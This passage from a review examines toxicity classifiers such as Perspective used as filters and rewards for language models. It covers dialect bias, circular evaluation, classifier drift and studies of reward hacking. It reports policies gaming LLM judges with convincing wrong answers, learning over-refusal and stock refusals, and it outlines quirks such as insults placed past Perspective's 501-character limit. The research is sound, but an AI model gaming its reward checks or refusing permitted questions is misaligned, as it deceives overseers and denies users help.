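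Identity terms account for many of the doubtful cases. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those flagged for scoring above 0.5. Among flagged outputs from the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained "gay" and 11.7% contained "Muslim", up from 3.9% for the unfiltered model. Outputs containing "gay" therefore made up a large part of what the classifier still flagged once most other flagged text was gone. This doesn't show that the model stopped writing about gay people. One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so the 30.2% should not be read as a false-positive rate.

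Dialect produced a similar disagreement between Perspective and people. The researchers used AAE and mainstream tweets as prompts and rated only the models' continuations.

| Model and prompt dialect | Probability of toxicity (Perspective) | Average human toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered, mainstream | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 |
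| Strictest filter, mainstream | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The two columns have different scales, because only the human figure is an average over single continuations, so the useful comparison is between dialects within each column. Perspective's figures were higher for AAE both before and after filtering, but human raters found about the same toxicity in both dialects. The human figures come from only 100 continuations per row and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest real difference could have gone unnoticed.

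The raters weren't a fully independent check either. They used a lightly adapted version of Perspective's annotation instructions, and nobody told them about dialect or reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs as a group member might. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications.

The two 2021 papers seem to disagree about text quality. Welbl and colleagues found almost no loss, with differences of at most 4% in how comprehensible, consistent and grammatical people found the continuations. But they asked about each continuation separately and used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which come from ordinary web text. In the GPT-2 study, crowdworkers chose between pairs of continuations of tweets, which makes small differences easier to notice, and the largest losses were after AAE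 prompts. A developer who checks quality only on standard prompts could miss these losses.

### Later evidence

Later research has mostly tested other effects of filtering or audited the filters themselves. No one seems to have directly replicated the dialect tests on a much larger or instruction-tuned model. The closest follow-ups trained or steered models of about the same size.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4 after toxicity filtering. As the filter got stricter, the models generated less toxic text but also got worse at recognising toxicity. A filter that kept 61% of the documents lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. The loss of data is unlikely to fully explain this drop, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of the documents raised performance by 0.7%. Models trained without the *least* toxic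 documents were the best at identifying toxicity. These findings support the claim that filtering reduces a model's understanding as well as its unwanted output, but they concern toxic language and general knowledge, not dialect.

At least one steering result is more encouraging. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) tests a method on GPT-2 Large with 2,019 pairs of AAE and mainstream prompts. One version reduced toxicity and made the continuations more fluent, especially after AAE prompts. However, the paper counts generated text as fluent when it has low perplexity, and a model that answered every AAE prompt in mainstream English could do well on this measure. The result therefore doesn't show that the model kept writing in AAE.

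Audits of newer filters suggest that they still remove AAE more often. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports a test of 16 automated filters, including toxicity, language and general quality filters, on web documents. Thirteen were more likely to remove documents identified as AAE than those identified as mainstream English. But the word-based tool that identified the dialect is a serious weakness. When annotators checked C4 documents that the tool rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers. Some of the filters may therefore have been right to remove the "AAE" documents. In a separate test on real AAE, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversation than tweets or song lyrics.

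The evidence on identity terms is similar. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups rarer in the data. A follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard called 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people unsafe or controversial, compared with 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other two guard models and a blocklist of sexual terms also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people at a higher rate.

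Two student annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. But the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so ordinary filtering probably has a lower error rate. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw data flagged 8.1%. Neither audit involved training a language model on the filtered text.

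### Quark: Perspective as the reward

Lu and colleagues provide a direct case of reinforcement learning with Perspective as the reward. Their algorithm, Quark, repeats three steps:

1. GPT-2 Large writes continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores them.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups by score and puts a special token in front of each one to mark its group.
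3. The model trains to predict the continuations in every group, given the group's token, with a KL penalty.

In the next round, the model writes new continuations after the token for the best group. It thus learns what text with good and bad scores looks like, and developers ask for text with good scores when they use the model.

On 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.520 to 0.035. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model rose only from 11.31 to 12.47. On fiction-writing prompts, which Quark had not trained on, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.610 to 0.018.

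The researchers also asked people to compare Quark's continuations with those of other models. Raters could call a pair a tie, and usually did.

| Model compared with Quark | Its probability of toxicity (Perspective) | Quark judged less toxic | Other model judged less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20% | 8% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
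| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO, also trained on Perspective | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

The first row shows a real gain: when raters saw a difference between Quark and the original GPT-2, they judged Quark less toxic three times out of four. The 72% tie rate is unsurprising because even GPT-2 seldom writes something toxic in a single attempt. If all prompts were equally risky, a 0.520 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that only about 3% of single continuations scored as toxic, so most pairs would contain nothing offensive.

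Measured by Perspective, Quark was about ten times less likely than DAPT to produce a toxic continuation, but raters judged the two equal. On the fiction prompts, they favoured Quark by 16% to 10%. Comparisons of single pairs can miss rare bad cases, so Quark may still have been better in those. But much of its apparent lead over DAPT could also come from having learned to get low scores from Perspective.

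One of the paper's side experiments shows that pressure for a high reward can reduce variety. When the model trained only on the best-scoring group, the probability of toxicity on validation prompts fell from 0.035 to 0.014. The share of distinct word pairs in its outputs also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of safe continuations. They don't report which kinds of language disappeared.

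### Circular evaluation

Perspective supplied both Quark's reward and its main test score, so the evaluation is circular and can't detect errors that the test shares with the reward. In the earlier example of two harmless sentences, optimal training cut the AAE sentence's share from 50% to 4.7%, which would lower the average toxicity score from 0.25 to 0.11. This would appear in a results table as a reduction in toxicity of more than half, although the model never wrote anything harmful.

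Hartmann and colleagues argue that the same problem affects much of the field. Researchers used Perspective to label data, trained models and classifiers on the labels, and graded the results with Perspective or with benchmarks built from its scores. A model that inherits Perspective's errors then scores well because the benchmark contains the same errors. Their position paper is based on published work and includes no experiment to measure how much this has inflated results. The false positives in the DeepMind study and the tie between Quark and DAPT suggest that the effect can be large.

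Testing with a different classifier helps only if it makes different errors. When Welbl and colleagues filtered finished outputs, they used a separate classifier so that Perspective would score only text it hadn't helped to select. But they had trained that classifier on Jigsaw's Civil Comments. If Jigsaw's annotators misread a dialect, both classifiers could have learned the same mistake. To filter the training data, they chose Perspective because it best matched the automatic test.

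Human ratings are a better check, and they are the reason to believe that Quark reduced toxicity. Raters can catch harmful outputs the classifier misses and harmless ones it flags. But they can't tell that a model has stopped using AAE, because they judge only what the model writes.

### Passing errors to the next classifier

Perspective's errors can also spread through the training data for other classifiers. Toxic comments are scarce in most datasets, so Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025), in *AugmenToxic*, used reinforcement learning to make a model *more* toxic and produce extra examples for training toxicity classifiers. They first taught FLAN-T5, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, to paraphrase. They then trained it using PPO with a KL penalty, giving a reward of +1 when Perspective scored a paraphrase at 0.7 or more and −10 otherwise.

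The model wrote nine paraphrases of each of 16,225 toxic Wikipedia comments. The researchers kept the 122,951 paraphrases that Perspective scored at 0.3 or higher. They labelled these as toxic, added the original comments and an equal number of harmless ones, and trained new classifiers on the whole set.

This procedure rewards false positives, whereas detoxification penalizes them. Harmless wording that Perspective overrates becomes more common and enters the next dataset labelled "toxic". The cut-off of 0.3 makes this easier, because Jigsaw interprets that score to mean that about three in ten readers would find the text toxic. In the 2019 disability test, "I am a blind person" scored 0.39 and would have passed. A false negative, such as a paraphrase that keeps an insult but words it subtly, may receive the penalty and drop out of the data, so the next classifier trains on fewer examples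 of implicit hate.

The source comments limit the first danger because human annotators had already labelled them as toxic, so a paraphrase is harmless only if the model loses the toxic meaning. The PPO run was also short, at no more than 20 steps.

Bodaghi and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the new data performed best. For data based on ToxiGen, a BERT classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.1%, compared with 96.8% using paraphrases from the same model before PPO. But the training and test examples came from the same generated dataset in each case. Perspective's scores had therefore influenced the test examples too, and each classifier was tested on different examples. The higher score could mean that the new classifier is better, or that text which Perspective rates as toxic is easier to recognise. Tests on human-labelled AAE and text containing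 identity terms would show whether the classifier had inherited Perspective's biases, but the published measures are overall accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

### The missing experiment on dialect

The experiments that measured dialect or identity used filtering and steering, while those that used Perspective as a reward measured other things.

| Study | How the classifier guided the model | What it measured by dialect or identity |
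|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Filtering and steering | Perplexity, and human ratings by dialect |
| Welbl and colleagues | Filtering and steering | Loss, and toxicity after AAE prompts |
| Lu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| Cao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| Bodaghi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Nothing |

No published study seems to have trained a model with Perspective as the reward and then tested how well it handled AAE or text about minority groups. The closest is *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), which uses PPO but with a reward model designed to reduce identity bias, so it can't show what an uncorrected classifier would do.

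A similar loss seems likely, because the scores that removed AAE from the training data would also lower its reward. But the size of the loss is hard to predict from filtering, because reinforcement learning can penalise only what the policy writes. If GPT-2 wrote AAE as rarely as it appears in C4, only about 60 of 85,000 continuations, one for each of Quark's training prompts, would be in the dialect. The direct pressure against AAE might then be weak. It could still be strong for a chatbot trained on conversations with AAE speakers, and penalties for profanity or slang could affect the dialect indirectly.

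The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model AAE prompts before and after training, ask speakers of the dialect to rate the continuations, and compare how often the model replies in AAE. They could also measure the change in loss on AAE and mainstream tweets. With Quark, they could check whether AAE becomes more common when they condition the model on a low-reward group. An increase would suggest that the model can still write the dialect but has learned to associate it with toxicity.

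## Training experiments: how models exploit a classifier's errors

The dialect experiments looked for harmless language that a model had lost. By contrast, when a model exploits a classifier, bad outputs that score well become more common. These outputs are often of a kind that the classifier's training data never included. A model that inherits a bias instead repeats a mistake the classifier makes about people's writing, such as giving a friendly sentence in African American English a high toxicity score. If a classifier misses veiled threats on forums, a model that learns to write more of them has both inherited and exploited the error.

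All but one of the experiments below use reinforcement learning; the other studies steering. The best controlled are those in which a language model grades mathematical answers to provide the reward, because a program can check whether the grades are correct. These experiments don't establish how far their results apply to toxicity classifiers.

### How to detect exploitation

To detect exploitation, researchers need a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. If the reward rises during training while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. The independent measure might also stay flat because the policy was unable to improve, so careful researchers repeat the training with a correct reward for comparison.

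Known correct answers are the best independent measure, since a program can check every output against them at every stage of training. Toxicity has no such answers, so human ratings are the natural substitute. They showed a tie between Quark and DAPT, even though Quark did far better on Perspective. But ratings are expensive, so researchers usually collect a few hundred after training ends, which is too late to show when the problem began.

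A second classifier can score every output with little effort. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues found that a policy rewarded by a small hate-speech classifier raised that classifier's score while a stronger classifier disagreed. Such disagreement is a warning, but someone still has to read the outputs to find out which classifier is wrong.

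Many detoxification studies, including those by Cao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, lack such a check because they used Perspective for both the reward and the main test score.

### Why agreement between classifiers is weak reassurance

Results measured with one classifier sometimes hold under another. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) steers a language model with a toxicity predictor trained on two million examples from a Jigsaw competition. The researchers used Perspective for the main test scores. Because Perspective's scores can change over time, they repeated the test with an open-weight toxicity classifier and got the same relative results.

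This is useful evidence that the comparison between methods did not depend on one version of Perspective. It is weaker evidence that the text was harmless, because two classifiers can rank several methods identically and still miss the same harmful outputs from all of them. Steering also does not change the model's parameters, so the model could not learn a classifier's weaknesses over many rounds in this experiment.

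The larger problem is shared training data, as with the output filter in the DeepMind study. The steering predictor and Detoxify both learned from Jigsaw's labels. Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most widely used open alternative to Perspective.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful texts, and a policy has learned to produce 100 harmful texts that the first one misses. The second will flag about 80 of them if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, but only 10 if it misses 90% of the texts that the first misses. Its overall miss rate can be 20% in either case, so published accuracy figures would not distinguish the two. Training makes the shared mistakes more common, because the harmful texts that cause them still earn a reward.

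### Wrong answers that convince a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO with no KL penalty to train two small Qwen2.5 models to solve grade-school word problems. The reward came from another language model, the judge, which read the problem and the solution and estimated whether the answer was right. The judge wasn't given the correct answers, but Wang used them to check the trained models' solutions to 200 held-out problems during training. The study pairs the two models with eight judges in twelve combinations, five of which appear here.

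| Judge | Policy's parameters | Answers accepted by the judge, start and step 150 | Answers actually correct, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

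The judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing, and it collapsed with the weaker judges.

Wang then repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. It might not have improved much under any reward in so short a run, although that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell under the judges.

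The exploits were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error. In one, every step was right until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The strongest Qwen judge scored it 0.82 out of 1. Such an answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so a developer who searched only for gibberish would miss it.

Better judges limited the damage. On Wang's scale, 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. Against the smaller policy, the Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters ended at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. Size alone was not enough to keep the level low, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters ended at 0.67 and an OLMo judge with 7 billion at 0.85. Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to end lower. The correlation across the twelve pairings was moderate, at −0.69, but the 95%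 interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14.

An alternative theory is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance gave evidence against this, since in both, the judge in the pairing with the wider gap was exploited sooner. But twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy.

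Wang also tested whether a second judge would have caught the exploits by giving a Llama judge the wrong answers that had passed the Qwen judges. The Llama judge accepted answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge hardly more often than ordinary wrong answers, and accepted those that had passed the stronger ones somewhat more often. This is better evidence for adding a judge from another model family than agreement between judges would be. But the Llama judge had accepted about half of all wrong answers before training, so it would often have accepted the exploits even if they worked no better on it than ordinary wrong answers.

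The accuracy of the policy's training samples rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise occurred because the policy's random samples had become more like the answer it was already most likely to give. That answer was right about as often as before, so anyone monitoring a run could mistake the rise for learning.

Toxicity metrics that use the worst of 25 samples per prompt have a related weakness. If 3% of a model's outputs are toxic and samples are independent, about 53% of prompts will get at least one toxic output. If the model instead writes the same text 25 times for each prompt, and that text is toxic for 3% of prompts, the figure drops to 3%, even though a single output is just as likely to be toxic as before.

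### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes that they were already making before training. Lyu and colleagues studied much rarer loopholes, stock responses that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept as correct even when given the right answer. They sorted these responses into 14 patterns and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against seven judges, for 300 GRPO steps per run.

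Before each run, they recorded every pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses of that kind they expected per step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Each step had 256 responses. In one run, the starting policy used one pattern in 2.46% of its responses and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for an exposure of about 4.3 accepted responses per step. The judge accepted another pattern more often, at 86%, but the policy used it in only 0.66% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.5. As predicted, the pattern with the higher exposure was the first to increase sharply, at step 40.

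Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy followed any of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues introduced them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers with some of the patterns mixed in. In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples.

One control run had no planted patterns and used a judge chosen because a policy had exploited it in an earlier study. The patterns appeared 5 times in 76,800 responses, and none became common. The judge had serious flaws, but the policy almost never produced a response that could reveal them. With another vulnerable judge, the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs with planted patterns and in none of the three matching runs without them.

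With planting, at least one pattern took off in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. A pattern took off if wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. The table compares how well different measurements predicted which patterns took off. The AUC is the chance that a measurement ranked a pattern that took off above one that didn't, in the 24 runs with the four main judges.

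| Measured before training | First pattern named correctly, out of 12 runs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Cannot distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

Auditing the judge alone was thus quite good at showing which patterns were risky, but it identified the first one to spread during training only half the time. The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its hard-problem runs, while the less accurate model it was built from was exploited in one.

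This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that better judges were harder to exploit, probably because the two studies involved different kinds of error. Wang measured AUC on answers that already contained the mistakes the policies later exploited. In the other study, the patterns were so rare in the policy's normal answers that an accuracy test on those answers included very few of them.

Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before it began to spread rapidly, because each pattern needed a few hundred rewarded responses to do so. But early exposure predicted only which exploit spread first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced it.

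Blocking one pattern didn't solve the problem either. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the pattern that had originally spread first, but another took its place, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

### What carries over to safety classifiers

The argument about exposure does not depend on the task being mathematics, so it should also hold for toxicity classifiers and guard models. The amount of planting needed will probably be different, because the easiest ways to score well on safety are already common.

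Refusals are the clearest case. Before safety training, Qwen3-4B refused 12.9% of test prompts in the mode without visible reasoning. If it refused training prompts at the same rate and the guard labelled every refusal safe, a training step with 256 responses would contain about 33 rewarded refusals. By comparison, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took off in the main mathematical runs was 1.92.

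The effect of difficulty may also carry over. With a yes-or-no reward and groups of q accepted responses, where q is a fraction, GRPO gives each accepted response in a group of eight a signal of

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q)).

A harmful response that a guard wrongly labels safe gets a signal of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight responses to pass, but about 0.35 if seven of the eight pass. Training would therefore reinforce exploits most on the prompts that a policy handles worst, which developers also tend to choose for safety training. The formula doesn't apply to graded rewards such as 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y), where the signal depends on the spread of the scores.

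The exact thresholds are less likely to transfer. Both mathematical studies used small policies, short runs and no KL penalty, and a penalty would discourage the policy from drifting towards strange text. Harm is also a matter of degree, so researchers can't count harmful outputs as reliably as wrong mathematical answers.

A judge that accepts a wrong answer has always made a mistake, but a model can exploit a toxicity classifier that hasn't made one. The classifier is correct to score a refusal to explain how to boil an egg as non-toxic. The mistake is using that score as the whole reward, because it doesn't measure whether the answer is useful.

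### Over-refusal, invented evidence and template answers

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models meant to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards were hand-written rules rather than a third-party classifier, so these experiments are about flawed safety rewards in general.

The first reward scored the model only on whether it refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. The second reward changed these amounts and added points for words that also appeared in a reference answer. The third added points for naming things on a list of what was in the image, and subtracted points for words found in neither that list nor the reference answer.

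The imbalance in the first reward favours refusal. The training set contained 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy that refused everything would average +0.12 points, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. A penalty of 0.01 per word widened the gap, because refusals are short. A second training set included 260 ambiguous questions, for which a refusal earned 2 points and an answer earned 0.5. On that set, refusing everything would average +0.72 points, and answering everything would average about zero.

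A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. It counted a response as reward hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly, ignored the question or fell back on a stock refusal. These are the rates after GRPO training without the ambiguous questions:

| Policy's parameters | Refusal only | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
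| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and better rewards both helped. With ambiguous questions included, the rate for the smallest model under the first reward rose to 48.1%, and refusals became more common. Even at 32 billion parameters, the first reward made 54.9% of answers worse than before reinforcement learning, according to the same judge. The second reward improved answers slightly on average at every size, but 26.4% of the largest model's answers got worse.

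The rates combine all the failures, so they don't show how often models refused needlessly or how often they invented evidence. They also include faults the models had before reinforcement learning. To separate out those earlier faults, Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common among these responses than overall, which suggests that training created some of the failures.

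The image keywords are most relevant to invented evidence. A model could earn the points for keywords by mentioning objects without using them to answer the question. Adding the keywords raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On the 320 test questions, an increase of 2.2 percentage points is only seven responses, but the rate rose at all four sizes.

On questions about charts, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a language model that judged whether a response was based on the image. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They take this as evidence that whether a check helps or harms depends on its reliability. But the task changed along with the check. Qwen3-VL-235B also judged the responses in both training and testing, so the improvement could partly reflect that model's own blind spots.

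To study template answers, Yao and colleagues built a deliberately bad reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, similar wording earned 1, and anything else lost 1, whatever the question. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation, produced rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% for the one with 8 billion.

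The researchers suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation. If so, the step that magnifies tiny differences between toxicity scores also protects somewhat against very large ones, though not much, since about half of the outputs were bad.

Rewards from a real guard model can also push a policy towards refusing nearly everything, as happened with Qwen3-4B when the guard's verdict was its only reward. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes the same risk for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and counters it by rewarding the policy for answering these harmless prompts.

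### Quirks that a policy could exploit

Other weaknesses have been found in audits or follow from how a reward is calculated, but nobody seems to have observed a policy exploiting them.

| Weakness | Evidence from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| A refusal earns a high safety reward | Seen with a guard model and with hand-written rules |
| A stock sentence earns a high reward | Seen with a reward designed to encourage it |
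| A guard reads refusal wording as safe despite harmful content | Possible, but seen only in audits |
| Perspective ignores text after the first 501 characters | Possible, but not shown in training |
| Bland sentences after an insult lower the toxicity score | Possible, but not shown in training |

The 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe is roughly 80 to 100 English words. It would matter little for the short continuations common in detoxification research, but many chatbot answers exceed it.

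Suppose a developer scores a whole answer in one call and uses 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y) as the reward. An insult in the first sentence might raise the toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.9. With β at 0.1, the best policy would make that answer about 3,000 times rarer, relative to a harmless one, than it was before training. The same insult after the 501st character would not change the reward, so the best policy would keep the original ratio between the two answers. In practice, a policy that learned to avoid early insults might also write fewer late ones, because the same parameters produce both.

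The sentence-level reward that Wu and colleagues used would fail more visibly. It is the toxicity score before a sentence minus the score after it. Once the text passed the limit, the two scores would be identical, so every later sentence would get a reward of zero, whether it was an apology or a threat. Neither version directly rewards late insults, but a second reward, such as one for lively or persuasive writing, could push a policy towards them because the toxicity reward would not penalize abuse past the limit.

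Bland text is a subtler problem because much of it is what a developer wants. Quark's outputs became less varied when it trained only on the best-scoring ones, which suggests that the policy narrowed towards safe phrases, but not that it learned to add pleasantries to insults.

Feng and colleagues tested guards on responses they had edited themselves. They did not measure how often a model combines refusal wording with a harmful answer, so that frequency is unknown.

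## Rescoring studies: what happens when the classifier changes or closes

A policy learns the quirks of whichever version of a classifier scores its outputs. Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective while researchers were using it to train and test models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users could not choose a version or consult a list of changes. Jigsaw ran an online group for announcements but warned its members that scores could change without notice.

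Some early changes to Perspective were public. In August 2017, it gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), which describes great improvement over the next three years. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* compares version 1 of the toxicity model, which did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", with version 5, which treated identity terms more equally. So Jigsaw numbered some versions, but the service returned scores without a version number.

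### Scoring the same text twice

Rescoring studies measure classifier drift, a change over time in the scores a classifier service gives to the same text. Researchers resubmit text that has published scores and compare the new scores with the old ones. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from the scoring. The studies involve no filtering, steering or reinforcement learning, although some of the text comes from models that used these methods.

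Scores also depend on choices outside the classifier. Gehman and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic in their paper but not in their code. Software can also request a score for the whole text or for one passage. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar problem in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. New grading criteria for its airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts on unchanged transcripts and reversed the order of two models.

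Some scorers also give different results when they score the same items twice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three language models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Switching versions replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. But scoring the proposals twice with an unchanged version also altered the list. After subtracting that effect, the version change accounted for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Without the repeat scoring, the model with 59% turnover would have seemed the most affected by its update, when the one with 39% was.

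### RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 and 2023

The main study of Perspective is Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues' *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020.

| Measure | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
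| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of the original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, and the version published at the EMNLP conference has the same figure. However, the paper's counts give 46%. Rounding the later count down to 11,000 would produce 49%, which may explain the discrepancy.

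About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Perspective's other attributes drifted as well, and the scores for threats changed the most.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. These are among the examples that Pozzobon and colleagues list:

| Prompt | Published score | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
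| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "They have made assloads of animated shorts" | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The older version apparently misclassified foreign names and technical terms, and missed some vulgar compound words. The multilingual model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 processes text character by character, which could help with such compounds, but nobody outside Jigsaw can confirm that it caused these changes. The examples are the most extreme ones, so they don't show that all 10,000 reclassified prompts were harmless. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that became non-toxic, which would fit a reduction in identity-term bias, but the study included no human ratings of the prompts.

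### Rankings and detoxification methods

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark that adds new models over time. For its toxicity test, each model generates five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores them when the model is added. Models added at different times could therefore have been scored by different versions of Perspective.

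In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of all 37 models. On toxic prompts, the share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose the most, from 35th place to 23rd, when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept its share of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models' scores had improved.

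Scores for recently added models didn't change, which suggests that Perspective's updates caused the other changes, even though HELM was only about six months old. An error in the rescoring procedure would probably have changed the recent models' scores too.

The 12-place rise is less significant than it sounds because the models in 17th to 34th place after rescoring all had shares between 0.083 and 0.101. With 5,000 independent outputs, sampling error alone would be about 0.004, several times the typical gap between neighbours in that range. The least toxic models stayed near the top. The study is therefore strong evidence that scores from different dates are not comparable, but weaker evidence that drift changed which models were clearly safer.

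HELM's own rules also affect the results. Its settings can make a model write the same continuation five times, but it counts identical toxic outputs only once and still divides by five. A model that repeated one toxic sentence five times would get a toxic share of 0.2 for that prompt instead of 1.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from GPT-2 Large and five detoxification methods, none of which uses reinforcement learning. DExperts, GeDi, PPLM and UDDIA use steering, and DAPT uses filtering. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, the method in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although its text had not changed. UDDIA's developers had published their results only months earlier, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall.

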